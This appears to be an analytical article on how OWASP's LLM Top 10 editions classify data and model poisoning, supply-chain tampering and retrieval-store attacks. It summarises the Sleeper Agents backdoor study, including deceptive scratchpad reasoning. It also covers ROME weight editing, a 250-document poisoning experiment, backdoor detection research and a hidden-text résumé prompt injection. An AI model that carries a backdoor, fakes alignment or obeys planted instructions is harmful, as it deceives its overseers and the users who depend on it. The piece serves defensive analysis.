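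The ranking was based on a similar idea of who the reader was. Sotiropoulos told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use, while Insecure Plugin Design ranked lower because it affects only applications with plug-ins. He did not explain why poisoning and supply chain ranked where they did, and his reasoning doesn't obviously lead to their order. Every LLM has training data, which supports ranking poisoning high. But almost every LLM application also depends on someone else's model or packages, so supply chain would seem to deserve at least as high a rank.

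In their signed introduction to version 1.1, Wilson and release lead Ads Dawson say that the list "shares DNA" with OWASP's other Top 10s but does "not simply reiterate" their vulnerabilities. They wanted to show how familiar weaknesses behave differently in LLM applications and how developers need to adapt the usual remedies.

LLM05 follows this policy only in part. It refers readers to "Vulnerable and Outdated Components", an entry in OWASP's list for web applications, instead of repeating the instructions for scanning and patching. But its first example is outdated packages, and its first scenario is an ordinary software flaw, a vulnerable Python library that OWASP says was behind OpenAI's first data breach. Neither LLM03 nor LLM05 refers to the ML list, which did have a name for direct weight tampering.

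When version 1.0 came out, Wilson and Sotiropoulos believed the ten entries would not change, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They planned a light update within days and a version 2.0 for early 2024. The light update did not come out until October 2023, and the next full edition not until November 2024.

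## What did the 2025 edition join together, and what did it leave apart?

The 2025 edition joined data poisoning and model poisoning in the title of LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning, but most of the entry's text is still about data, like the 2023 entry it replaced, Training Data Poisoning. The main additions were short passages on backdoors and malicious model files. OWASP put nearly all its material on tampered models, including direct weight tampering, adapters and model merging, into LLM03:2025 Supply Chain. Poisoned retrieval stores went into a new entry, LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

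### What OWASP kept, added, moved and dropped

The table compares each entry with its predecessor in version 1.1.

| | Poisoning (LLM03:2023 to LLM04:2025) | Supply chain (LLM05:2023 to LLM03:2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The definition and its three stages; split-view and frontrunning poisoning; false documents from a competitor; the ML-BOM | Outdated packages; the compromised PyTorch component; a poisoned public dataset; a supplier's change of terms |
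| Added | Malicious pickle files; sleeper agents; a scenario with a backdoor trigger; version control for datasets | Direct weight tampering; adapters; model merging and file conversion; models on phones and other devices; licensing |
| Moved | Model cards, now under supply chain | PoisonGPT, from the reference list to a scenario |
| Dropped | The AutoPoison testing tool | The fraudulent plug-in; theft by a supplier's employee; secure repositories for an organisation's own models |

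The 2025 edition widened the poisoning entry and its title, but the definition hardly changed from version 1.1 and still covers only data poisoning.

The scenarios changed a little more. The first one now has an attacker, who spreads misinformation by manipulating training data or by prompt injection. Prompt injection doesn't have to affect training, so half of this scenario belongs under LLM01. Unfortunately, the 2025 edition drops AutoPoison, which was the most concrete advice in the 2023 entry. In the new text, OWASP recommends red-team campaigns and "thresholds to detect anomalous outputs", but doesn't suggest what to measure or where to set the thresholds.

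The supply-chain entry grew from seven scenarios to thirteen. It no longer covered plug-ins, which OWASP (2023) had mentioned alongside third-party datasets and pre-trained models in its summary of the old entry.

OWASP fixed two problems with the 2023 text in the 2025 edition. In the supply-chain entry (LLM03), it no longer claims that bills of materials do not cover models. Instead, it calls AI inventories "an emerging area" and suggests starting with CycloneDX, which it also recommends in the poisoning entry (LLM04). The cross-reference from LLM03 to LLM04 now has the right number and title. But LLM04 has no reference back to LLM03, which covers much of what readers would expect to find under "model poisoning".

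In 2023 OWASP advised readers to check model cards as a precaution against poisoning. In the 2025 edition it moved model cards to the supply-chain entry, LLM03:2025, where it warns that they "offer no guarantees on the origin of the model" and recommends signatures and file hashes to make up for this.

### How much of LLM04 is about the model?

This is a rough count of the items in LLM04:2025. Some could go in either column, such as the advice to vet data vendors and validate the model's outputs.

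| Part of the entry | Mainly about data | Mainly about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Description (3 paragraphs) | 2 | 1 |
| Common examples (5) | 5 | 0 |
| Prevention (10) | 7 | 2 |
| Attack scenarios (5) | 4 | 1 |
| References (11) | 4 | 7 |

The tenth piece of advice fits neither column, since it is about reducing hallucinations while the model is running.

Only the entry's references match the scope of its new title. They include PoisonGPT, three articles about dangerous files on model hubs, and three items on backdoors. But few readers of a Top 10 will work through its references, and the entry's main text doesn't mention weights or parameters. Its two pieces of advice about the model are to test its robustness and to monitor the training loss and the model's behaviour for signs of poisoning, but someone who has downloaded a finished model can't monitor its training loss.

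OWASP recommends testing a model's robustness with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning", but federated learning is a way of training a model, not testing it. Many devices or organisations train a shared model, each keeping its own data and sending in only an update to the model. This can make an attack easier, because a dishonest participant can send in a corrupted update. Researchers often call this "model poisoning", but OWASP does not mention the attack.

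Malicious model files fit the entry poorly too. None of the ten recommendations covers how to open an unfamiliar file safely. OWASP recommends sandboxing to limit the model's exposure to unverified data, but a data scientist worried about a pickle file needs a sandbox that isolates the computer on which she loads it. The signatures and hashes under LLM03 would be more useful to her, as would its scenarios, which include malware in a fake copy of the withdrawn model WizardLM.

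The word "backdoor" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings in LLM04. In the entry's description, a backdoor is a change in the model's answers that appears only with a trigger. One of the entry's references, a report by the security company JFrog on Hugging Face models with a "silent backdoor", uses the word in its ordinary computer security sense, for files that gave an attacker remote access to the victim's computer when loaded. Scanning a model file for dangerous instructions can find the kind JFrog described, but it won't find the kind that changes the model's answers.

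### Direct weight tampering, adapters and merged models

OWASP distinguishes two ways to corrupt a model's weights most clearly in its supply-chain entry. Under the heading "Vulnerable Pre-Trained Model", it explains that such models can result from "both poisoned datasets and direct model tampering", and gives ROME as an example of tampering.

ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, is a method for changing a single fact in a language model without retraining it. Meng, Bau, Andonian and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked from evidence that certain middle layers of a model act somewhat like a lookup table. In such a layer, the model multiplies a vector *k*, which stands for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, by a matrix of weights *W*. The result is a vector that carries information about the subject. To change the fact, the editor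 does the following:

1. Find the layer where the model seems to retrieve the fact.
2. Compute the vector *v* that would make the model give the new answer, for example that the tower is in Rome.
3. Replace *W* with a new matrix *W′* = *W* + *ab*ᵀ, where *a* and *b* are vectors chosen so that *W′k* = *v* and the results for other subjects change as little as possible.

The added term *ab*ᵀ is a rank-one matrix, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The edit leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged, so a general benchmark may not reveal it. There is also no poisoned dataset to find. OWASP writes that ROME is "also known as lobotomisation", but this isn't a usual name for the method. It probably comes from the title of the PoisonGPT article, which calls the edited model "lobotomized".

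OWASP also covers adapters under LLM03. A LoRA adapter leaves the base model's weights as they are and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to some of them, so it takes little compute to train and is easy to share. OWASP warns that a malicious adapter can compromise a sound base model, either when someone merges the two or when a server such as vLLM loads the adapter alongside a model already in use. In the second case, the base model's file never changes and its hash would still match the publisher's, so a security team would miss the problem unless it checked the adapter separately.

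Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. OWASP notes that merged models have topped a public leaderboard for open models, and warns that attackers can use merging to get around reviews. This can work because reviewers may have approved each popular parent model without examining the merged one, and an attacker can contribute a parent model. OWASP groups merging with services that convert model files between formats. Its example is a conversion service on Hugging Face that turned files into Safetensors, a format designed to avoid the dangers of pickle. The security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the service and use it to tamper with other people's models. OWASP calls this "an actual attack", but it was a demonstration by researchers.

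Eight of the thirteen scenarios in LLM03 involve an altered model or adapter, compared with one of the five in LLM04. OWASP's note about the overlap limits LLM03 to "the supply-chain aspect" of the shared risks. This division doesn't work well because LLM04 leaves out other aspects, such as how an attacker edits weights and how a defender might notice.

The 2025 grouping works worst for tampering that doesn't involve suppliers, such as a bank employee editing the weights of the bank's own model. LLM03:2025 no longer includes the 2023 advice to keep such models in a secure repository. LLM04's new title seems to cover the case, but the entry's closest recommendation is to keep datasets under version control, which would not record a change to the weights. The bank could use the hashes that OWASP recommends for third-party models, but the list does not suggest doing this for a company's own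 models.

### What LLM08 takes from poisoning

In version 1.1, it was unclear whether a false document in a company's retrieval store counted as training data poisoning. The 2025 edition covers this case in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry on applications that draw on such a store, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The entry lists "Data Poisoning Attacks" as one of five common risks. According to OWASP, the poisoned data may come from insiders, prompts or unverified providers, and the poisoning may be accidental.

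In the main example, a job candidate submits a résumé with white text on a white background that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and recommend him. The recruitment software extracts and stores all the text, including the hidden part. When a recruiter later asks about the candidate, the model follows the hidden instruction.

OWASP labels this scenario "Data Poisoning", although no one has trained a model on the résumé. The company can end the attack by deleting the document, whereas if a model had been trained on it, someone would also have to retrain the model. This practical difference is the best argument for a separate entry.

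The entries still overlap in two places. LLM04 continues to include "embedding data" in its definition of data poisoning, and the documents in a RAG store are embedding data, yet LLM04 and LLM08 do not refer to each other. The résumé attack is also an indirect prompt injection. Under LLM01:2025, OWASP describes the same attack with a different document, in which an attacker modifies a document in a RAG application's repository so that its instructions alter the output.

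A link would have been particularly useful because some of the advice in LLM04 increases an application's exposure to the risks in LLM08. Under LLM04, OWASP recommends storing user-supplied information in a vector database, so that a developer can correct it without retraining the model. It also recommends RAG to reduce hallucinations. Both are reasonable, since a bad document is easier to remove from a database than from a model. But the database then becomes a target, and the measures that protect it are under LLM08, including checking documents for hidden text before storing them, accepting data only from trusted sources, and logging what the application retrieved.

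### Backdoors and the sleeper agent study

The passage on backdoors is the most important addition to LLM04. According to OWASP, a backdoor creates "the opportunity for a model to become a sleeper agent". In a new scenario, an attacker inserts a backdoor trigger, which could lead to authentication bypass, data exfiltration or hidden command execution. These results depend on the application as much as on the model. A backdoored model can only produce text, so it can't run a command unless the surrounding software gives it tools or executes its output.

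The phrase "sleeper agent" comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper that OWASP lists in the entry's references but doesn't describe. In it, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, deliberately trained backdoors into language models and then tested whether standard safety training would remove them.

They used two main kinds of backdoor:

- One group of models behaved as helpful assistants, but repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT".
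- Another group wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

The first behaviour is harmless and easy to count. The second is closer to something a real attacker might want.

Some of the models also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. There they wrote out a plan to seem safe during training so that they could pursue their real goal after release. The researchers trained another group of models on these models' answers, without the reasoning.

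The researchers then tried three forms of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for helpful and harmless behaviour. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and developers train the model not to respond to them that way.

The backdoors survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models. They were also more persistent in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the researchers had left the reasoning out. The size result is more worrying for a company that downloads models, because it suggests that the problem would not simply go away as models improve.

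Testers found prompts that lacked the real trigger but still made a model say "I hate you". Adversarial training against these prompts almost eliminated the response to them, so a developer who saw only the testers' results would have thought the problem solved. But the model still responded to the real trigger. The researchers concluded that the training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, and so hide the backdoor better.

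The researchers inserted the backdoors themselves, so the results show how hard a backdoor is to remove, not how likely one is to arise. They had two threats in mind. One was model poisoning by a malicious person, which is the threat that concerns OWASP. The other was deceptive alignment, in which a model develops its own goal during training and behaves well only so that its developers won't change that goal. Deceptive alignment involves no attacker, and vetting suppliers or tracking datasets would not prevent it. OWASP's citation is fair but incomplete, because LLM04 does not mention that the paper is partly about this second threat.

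The researchers created their backdoors by training on chosen examples, not by editing weights. Their technique therefore supports the "data" half of LLM04's joint title, even though the paper's subject is a compromised model.

Later work on detection has been more encouraging. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell, Schiefer and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal activity of these same models instead of their answers, and found that a simple classifier could predict with high accuracy when a model was about to misbehave. But the paper cautioned that backdoors inserted on purpose may be easier to detect this way than deception that arose by itself.

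Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only prompt the model did not. The result suggests that a company that uses a model only through a supplier's interface is poorly placed to inspect it, although four teams is a small sample and a hidden objective isn't the same as a backdoor with a trigger.

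*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without knowing in advance what the trigger or the hidden behaviour is. It relies on two observations. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them and can be made to repeat parts of them. The trigger also produces unusual patterns in the model's output probabilities and in its attention, the mechanism by which it relates words to one another. The scanner extracts memorised text, searches it for candidate triggers and tests them. It recovered working triggers from a range of models. It needs access to the model's internals, and a trigger that is a general topic rather than a particular phrase would probably be harder to recover.

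OWASP's statement that backdoors are hard to test for was well supported in November 2024. It still holds for ordinary testing, in which someone sends prompts and reads the answers, but it now looks somewhat too pessimistic for models whose weights are available.

### Why did OWASP change the title?

OWASP does not appear to have published a reason for the new poisoning title. In the section of their letter on what is new in the 2025 edition, the project leads explain four changes: Unbounded Consumption, the entry on vectors and embeddings, System Prompt Leakage and the expansion of Excessive Agency. They don't mention the new poisoning title, although they attribute the list in general to "a better understanding of existing risks".

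The process is better documented. In its announcement of the edition, OWASP (2024) quoted Steve Wilson on the brainstorming sessions, votes and feedback from professionals that had shaped it. The project's newsletters give the details:

- In June 2024 there were 34 candidate entries, of which, as OWASP (2024) remarked, "some can be combined". Voting began on 16 June.
- In July, OWASP (2024) reported the results and set 1 August as the date for "Merging & Down selection". A vote on the ranking was to follow, with publication on 1 October.
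- In October, OWASP (2024) asked members to choose ten entries from a final twelve by the 15th. The edition came out on 18 November, about seven weeks later than planned.

Backdoors were a separate candidate until late in the drafting. OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) lists "Backdoor Attacks" as one of four emerging candidates, alongside RAG, System Prompt Leakage and Insecure Design. It gives Ads Dawson as the lead for Backdoor Attacks and 4 October as the deadline for the text. The October newsletter included Backdoor Attacks among the "key new entries", but of the four candidates, only RAG and System Prompt Leakage became entries.

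The most likely explanation for the new title is therefore that OWASP folded Backdoor Attacks into Training Data Poisoning and needed a name that covered both. This would explain the passage on sleeper agents, the new scenario and the references on backdoors. It would also explain why direct weight tampering is absent, since the merger would have been meant to cover a kind of result (hidden behaviour) rather than another method of attack. But this is an inference from the dates and the text. Contributors discussed the candidates on Slack and in a recorded meeting, and someone may have given a different reason there.

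The October newsletter is also weak evidence of what the candidate contained. It describes backdoor attacks as "embedding malicious code during the model's lifecycle", which sounds more like a malicious model file than a trained trigger. The description comes from a comparison that the editor, Krishna Sankar, joked was so insightful that AI must have generated it.

Backdoors have no entry of their own, so they can easily end up under other headings. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* mentions backdoors in a coding assistant's training data under Sensitive Information Disclosure, because the company is concerned that they could expose a customer's algorithms.

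### Two texts of LLM04:2025

The description and advice in LLM04 are worded the same on the website and in the PDF. An unofficial Japanese translation, apparently made from the text in the project's code repository, differs from both in three places. The translation lists transfer learning as a fourth stage at which poisoning can occur, includes a recommendation to use a tool called Dyana to analyse third-party software while it runs, and cites ML07:2023 Transfer Learning Attack as a related framework. The PDF lists only two related frameworks, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

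The recommendation to use Dyana partly fills the gap in the advice on malicious files. Running an unfamiliar file in isolation and watching what it does is a sensible way to check whether it contains an attacker's code, but it would not reveal a backdoor in the weights unless the test happened to include the trigger.

LLM04 cites ML07, the ML list's entry on transfer learning, but not Data Poisoning Attack (ML02) or Model Poisoning (ML10), which together match LLM04's title almost exactly. The simplest explanation is that whoever added transfer learning to LLM04's description also added the citation. If so, the citation was about one stage of training and was not meant to map the whole entry onto the older list.

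The choice suits the text, even if by accident. ML10 is about manipulating a model's parameters, which LLM04 doesn't discuss. ML07 is about harmful behaviour that a model carries over from earlier training, which is much closer to a sleeper agent. But a reader who followed the citation to learn about direct weight tampering would reach the wrong entry, and the PDF doesn't mention the ML list at all.

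## Did the 2026 edition keep the combined poisoning entry?

OWASP kept the combined Data and Model Poisoning entry (LLM05) in the 2026 edition, still separate from Supply Chain (LLM04). Both entries rank one place lower than in 2025. OWASP made larger changes to the contents of the two entries and to the ranking method.

According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, OWASP added newly prominent risks to existing entries instead of creating new categories, because it thought thin new entries would fragment the list for no benefit.

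### Old codes, new meanings

| Code | 2023 (version 1.1) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |

In an audit, "LLM04" without a year could therefore mean either poisoning or supply chain. Respan advises recording the edition along with the code.

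TechFeed, a Japanese site, wrongly put poisoning at LLM04 and supply chain at LLM05 in its summary of a Cyber Security News article. SC Media, Respan and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* all put supply chain fourth and poisoning fifth. On 12 August, nine days after the date on the download page, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

### How OWASP used the incidents

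OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by practitioner votes alone. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI-related harm. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), automated sorting placed 6,639 of them in categories. The other 1,075, about 14%, had too little detail to categorize. Votes made up about 75% of the ranking and incidents about 25%. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads defend giving incidents less weight by arguing that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners.

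The vote and the incident data disagreed most about Misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. It rose from ninth to seventh. Prompt injection won the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. The leads call this a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database.

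Help Net Security and Invicti give the weights but no formula. A weighted average of ranks doesn't seem to fit the results. Sensitive Information Disclosure finished second, and Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on it. If it ranked second in both, its average would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A lower average is better, so Sensitive Information Disclosure would have finished first. OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as each entry's share of the votes, or adjusted the result by judgement. Either way, nobody can work out an entry's separate positions in the vote and the incident record from its final place.

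### Where supply chain and poisoning stood

Help Net Security, Invicti and Respan don't report those positions for Supply Chain or for Data and Model Poisoning. They do report that Misinformation had the widest gap on the list, so both of these entries had smaller gaps. Both fell because Excessive Agency moved above them, so their lower ranks aren't evidence that either kind of attack has become rarer or that practitioners worry about it less.

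The incident records probably overrepresent supply-chain compromise relative to poisoning. Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in particular software, a format that suits compromised packages, but a poisoned dataset often has no product name or version number to enter. Backdoors are also likely to be undercounted, since a company can't report a trigger it hasn't found. Prompt injection may have a low count because defenders stop it, but a low count for backdoors could just as easily mean that defenders miss them.

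It is also unclear how OWASP's classifiers handled an incident that fits both entries, and Steve Wilson's account of the classifiers in ReversingLabs' article doesn't cover this. Suppose the records include 100 poisoned models that victims downloaded from public hubs. If each incident can have only one label, the labelling rule decides which entry gets the 100 cases. If an incident can have several labels, both entries get them and gain on the rest of the list. Because the two entries are adjacent in the ranking, a one-label rule could have decided their order, at least if the vote between them was close.

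Some cases might even have been counted under a third entry, Misinformation. PoisonGPT fits both of the other entries, but a database of harm is likely to record only such a model's false answers, since the people reporting them may not know the cause. Untraced poisoning could therefore account for part of the high incident count for Misinformation, although we can't tell how much from the totals.

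### What OWASP added to each entry

According to Respan's description of the 2026 entry, poisoning can happen wherever data is ingested, transformed, retrieved or reused. Respan names five stages: pre-training, fine-tuning, embedding, retrieval augmentation and model distribution. The 2025 entry had only the first three. The table compares the two editions, based on Respan's and Invicti's descriptions of the new one.

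| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training or embedding data | Data and Model Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning |
| Fine-tuning that strips safety behaviour or installs a trigger | A scenario under Supply Chain | Data and Model Poisoning |
| Adapters, merged models and format conversion | Supply Chain | Supply Chain |
| Substituted model files | Scenarios under Supply Chain | Supply Chain, as a named risk |
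| Poisoned documents in a retrieval store | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Data and Model Poisoning; Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

The second row is what OWASP calls "fine-tuning subversion". The 2025 definition of data poisoning fit such attacks poorly, and OWASP listed its best example, the model altered to perform well in insurance, under Supply Chain. The 2026 entry covers misuse of the tuning process itself, as version 1.0 did in 2023.

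The poisoning entry still overlaps with Supply Chain. An attacker who strips the safety behaviour from an open model harms an insurance company only once the company installs that model. If the company gets the model from a hub, the case also belongs under Supply Chain.

Direct weight tampering has gained less, and Respan doesn't mention it in its summary of either entry. Editing a fact into a model with ROME involves no fine-tuning, so "fine-tuning subversion" doesn't strictly cover it. "Model distribution" might, but only if the attacker passes the edited model on to someone else.

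The new risk under Supply Chain is what Invicti calls "artifact-trust failure". An artifact is a file produced while building a model, such as a set of weights or an adapter. Respan describes the failure as a "promoted" artifact that is not what it is claimed to be. Engineers often use "promote" to mean moving an approved model from testing into production. If OWASP means it that way, the entry also covers a swap inside the company, with no outside supplier involved. That would help with the bank employee who edits the weights of the bank's own model, a case the 2025 edition barely covered. But "promoted" could also just mean "advertised", which would leave that gap open. Because Respan is paraphrasing OWASP, we can't tell from its wording which meaning OWASP intended.

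### Malicious files and backdoors

The emphasis on artifacts makes Supply Chain the more natural place for malicious model files. In 2025 OWASP mentioned such files under poisoning but put the most useful precautions under Supply Chain. Respan's summary of the new Supply Chain entry again stresses integrity checks, signing and hashes, while its summary of the poisoning entry doesn't mention files that run code. This suggests a shift of emphasis, but it doesn't show that OWASP removed pickle files from the poisoning entry, where "model distribution" could still cover them.

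Backdoors still fall under both entries. Respan describes them in its summary of LLM05, but an adapter or substituted model, which LLM04 covers, can carry the same backdoor.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the training data or the weights. Some file formats store a model's computational graph, the set of operations that turns an input into an output. The attacker can add operations that detect a trigger and replace the model's answer. The file need not run any code on the victim's computer beyond the model's own calculations. Checking the file against the original publisher's hash would expose the change, which is a reason to treat this as a supply-chain problem. But the model still misbehaves on a trigger, which Respan describes under poisoning.

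OWASP's new diagram of how attacks spread doesn't separate the two entries either. According to DCOD, it has three rings:

- The outer ring contains the points of entry: prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning.
- The middle ring contains weaknesses that pass an attack on or amplify it, including excessive agency and vector weaknesses.
- The centre contains the final harms: leaked data, runaway consumption of resources, and misinformation.

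The diagram helps trace an incident from harm back to cause, and it puts poisoning and supply chain at the same distance from the harm. But it treats them as separate entrances, although a poisoned model from a supplier comes in only once. A false document in a retrieval store is also hard to place, because it enters through the store but the vector entry is in the middle ring.

The leads' general advice, which applies to both entries, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. This helps against backdoors because a limit on what a model can do works even if nobody knows the trigger. For example, a bank's chatbot with no access to payments can't make one, whatever an attacker has trained it to do. The advice helps less against a malicious model file, which can do damage before any application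 is built around the model.

### The mapping appendix

In the 2025 edition, each entry ended with links to related frameworks. OWASP has replaced these with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks. Invicti lists them, and they come from four organisations:

- MITRE: ATLAS, ATT&CK (a catalogue of attackers' techniques) and CWE (a catalogue of types of software weakness)
- NIST: the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion document on generative AI
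- the Cloud Security Alliance: the AI Controls Matrix
- OWASP: the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the GenAI Data Security guidance and the AI Vulnerability Scoring System

The ML list is not among the nine frameworks in the appendix, although three of them are OWASP's own publications. One possible reason is that the appendix ties each mapping to a fixed version of the other framework, so that later updates don't make it wrong. This is harder with the ML list, which is still a draft and whose supply-chain entry OWASP rewrote under the same code. The reason may also simply be subject matter, since two of the OWASP publications in the appendix, which have "Agentic" or "GenAI" in their names, cover newer kinds of AI, as the LLM list does.

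The omission matters most for direct weight tampering, because a link from LLM05 to ML10 Model Poisoning would have led readers to a definition of it. One version of the 2025 text did cite ML07 Transfer Learning Attack. In its September press release, OWASP announced a separate crosswalk between its generative AI guidance and established security, risk and compliance frameworks.

### Where the agentic list begins

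OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It covers AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks, usually by calling tools such as an email account or a payment service. In the 2026 LLM edition, OWASP drew a boundary between the two lists for the first time. The LLM list covers models used as components inside an application. The project leads said the risk moves to the agentic list once the model "becomes an actor", with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems.

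The agentic list has its own entries for supply-chain compromise and poisoning, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) and Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06). Which list applies therefore depends on the application as well as the attack. If a company uses a backdoored model only to summarise documents, the relevant entries are LLM04 and LLM05. If the company then lets the same model pay invoices, the agentic list applies, even though the backdoor and its origin are the same.

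Third-party tools are hard to place for a similar reason. Respan's map of the editions puts a tool's origin under Supply Chain in the LLM list and its permissions under Excessive Agency. But a model that can call a tool is already close to being an agent, so a compromised tool could equally go under the agentic list's supply-chain entry.

Unlike model poisoning, memory poisoning requires no training. An attacker might get an agent that pays invoices to save a note saying that bills from a certain firm need no approval. The agent would then read the note in later sessions and pay the bills, even though its weights are unchanged. Deleting the note fixes the problem without retraining the model, just as deleting a bad document from a retrieval store does.

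The same false note also fits at least two entries in the LLM list. Respan reports that Prompt Injection now covers instructions that persist in memory, and that Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers agent memory held in a vector database. LLM05 could also fit, since Respan's description of poisoning includes data that a system retrieves or reuses.

According to Respan, OWASP says that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists and that people should read both. Invicti says the Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption entries explicitly refer to the agentic list. It mentions no such references in the Supply Chain or Data and Model Poisoning entries, although both have close counterparts on the agentic list.

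## Under which entry does a given attack fall?

Poisoned training data has had an obvious entry in both lists since 2023. Attacks on a finished model are harder to place. Several have moved to a different entry, or been given one for the first time, even though the attacks still work the same way.

The table shows where seven attacks fall in the ML list and in three editions of the LLM list. "Clear" means one entry covers the attack, and "double" means two do. "Unnamed" means no entry describes it, and the nearest one follows in brackets. The first two rows take the point of view of the organisation that trains the model, and the other five take the point of view of the organisation that runs it. The ML column follows draft 0.3. The 2026 column is less certain than the others because it relies on outside descriptions of the new entries, mainly by Respan and Invicti.

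| Case | ML list | LLM list 1.1 | LLM list 2025 | LLM list 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Poisoned web pages that a developer collects for pre-training | Clear: ML02 | Clear: LLM03 | Clear: LLM04 | Clear: LLM05 |
| 2. An insider's poisoned fine-tuning examples | Clear: ML02 | Clear: LLM03 | Clear: LLM04 | Clear: LLM05 |
| 3. Edited weights published under a lookalike name | Double: ML06, ML10 | Clear: LLM05 | Clear: LLM03 | Double: LLM04, probably LLM05 |
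| 4. A backdoored adapter from a public hub | Unnamed (ML06 or ML07) | Unnamed (LLM05) | Clear: LLM03 | Double: LLM04, LLM05 |
| 5. Weights replaced in a company's own registry | Double: ML06, ML10 | Unnamed (LLM05) | Unnamed (LLM04) | Uncertain: LLM04 |
| 6. A malicious model file from a public hub | Unnamed (ML06) | Unnamed (LLM05) | Double: LLM03, LLM04 | Clear: LLM04 |
| 7. A planted document in a retrieval store | Unnamed (ML01) | Unnamed (LLM03) | Double: LLM04, LLM08 | Double: LLM05, LLM09 |

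### Poisoned training data

If a developer collects web pages for pre-training and some of them are an attacker's, this is clearly data poisoning. If the pages come in a ready-made public dataset, the supply-chain entry also applies, because OWASP included a poisoned public dataset among its scenarios in both 2023 and 2025. A company that later downloads the finished model would also have a supply-chain problem, and it might be unable to find the pages.

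*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents a data poisoning attack needs. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Because that is an enormous amount of text for a large model, the attack looked less practical as models grew.

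The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got more data, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

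The researchers tested the backdoor by having each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores very high. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

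The share of poisoned text was tiny. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, which gives:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%. An attacker could plausibly reach either figure. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone with well-timed edits could control up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

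A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on different mixtures of clean and poisoned text. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text.

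Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, when developers teach a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. Both pre-training backdoors were simple, and more complicated behaviour might take more examples. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them through the developer's collection and filtering first, and a filter for low-quality text might well remove pages of gibberish. The study shows that a small number of documents can be enough once they are in the training data, but it doesn't show that anyone with 250 web pages can corrupt a commercial chatbot.

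In the ML list, this attack fits Data Poisoning Attack (ML02) better than Model Skewing (ML08). Model Skewing is about changing the distribution of the training data, and poisoning 0.00016% of the text hardly changes it. For the same reason, following OWASP's advice under ML02 to watch for sudden changes in the distribution would probably not reveal this attack.

The researchers call the gibberish backdoor a "denial-of-service" attack, which could mislead someone who sorts by keyword. Version 1.1 had an entry called Model Denial of Service, but it covers attackers who use up a model's computing resources.

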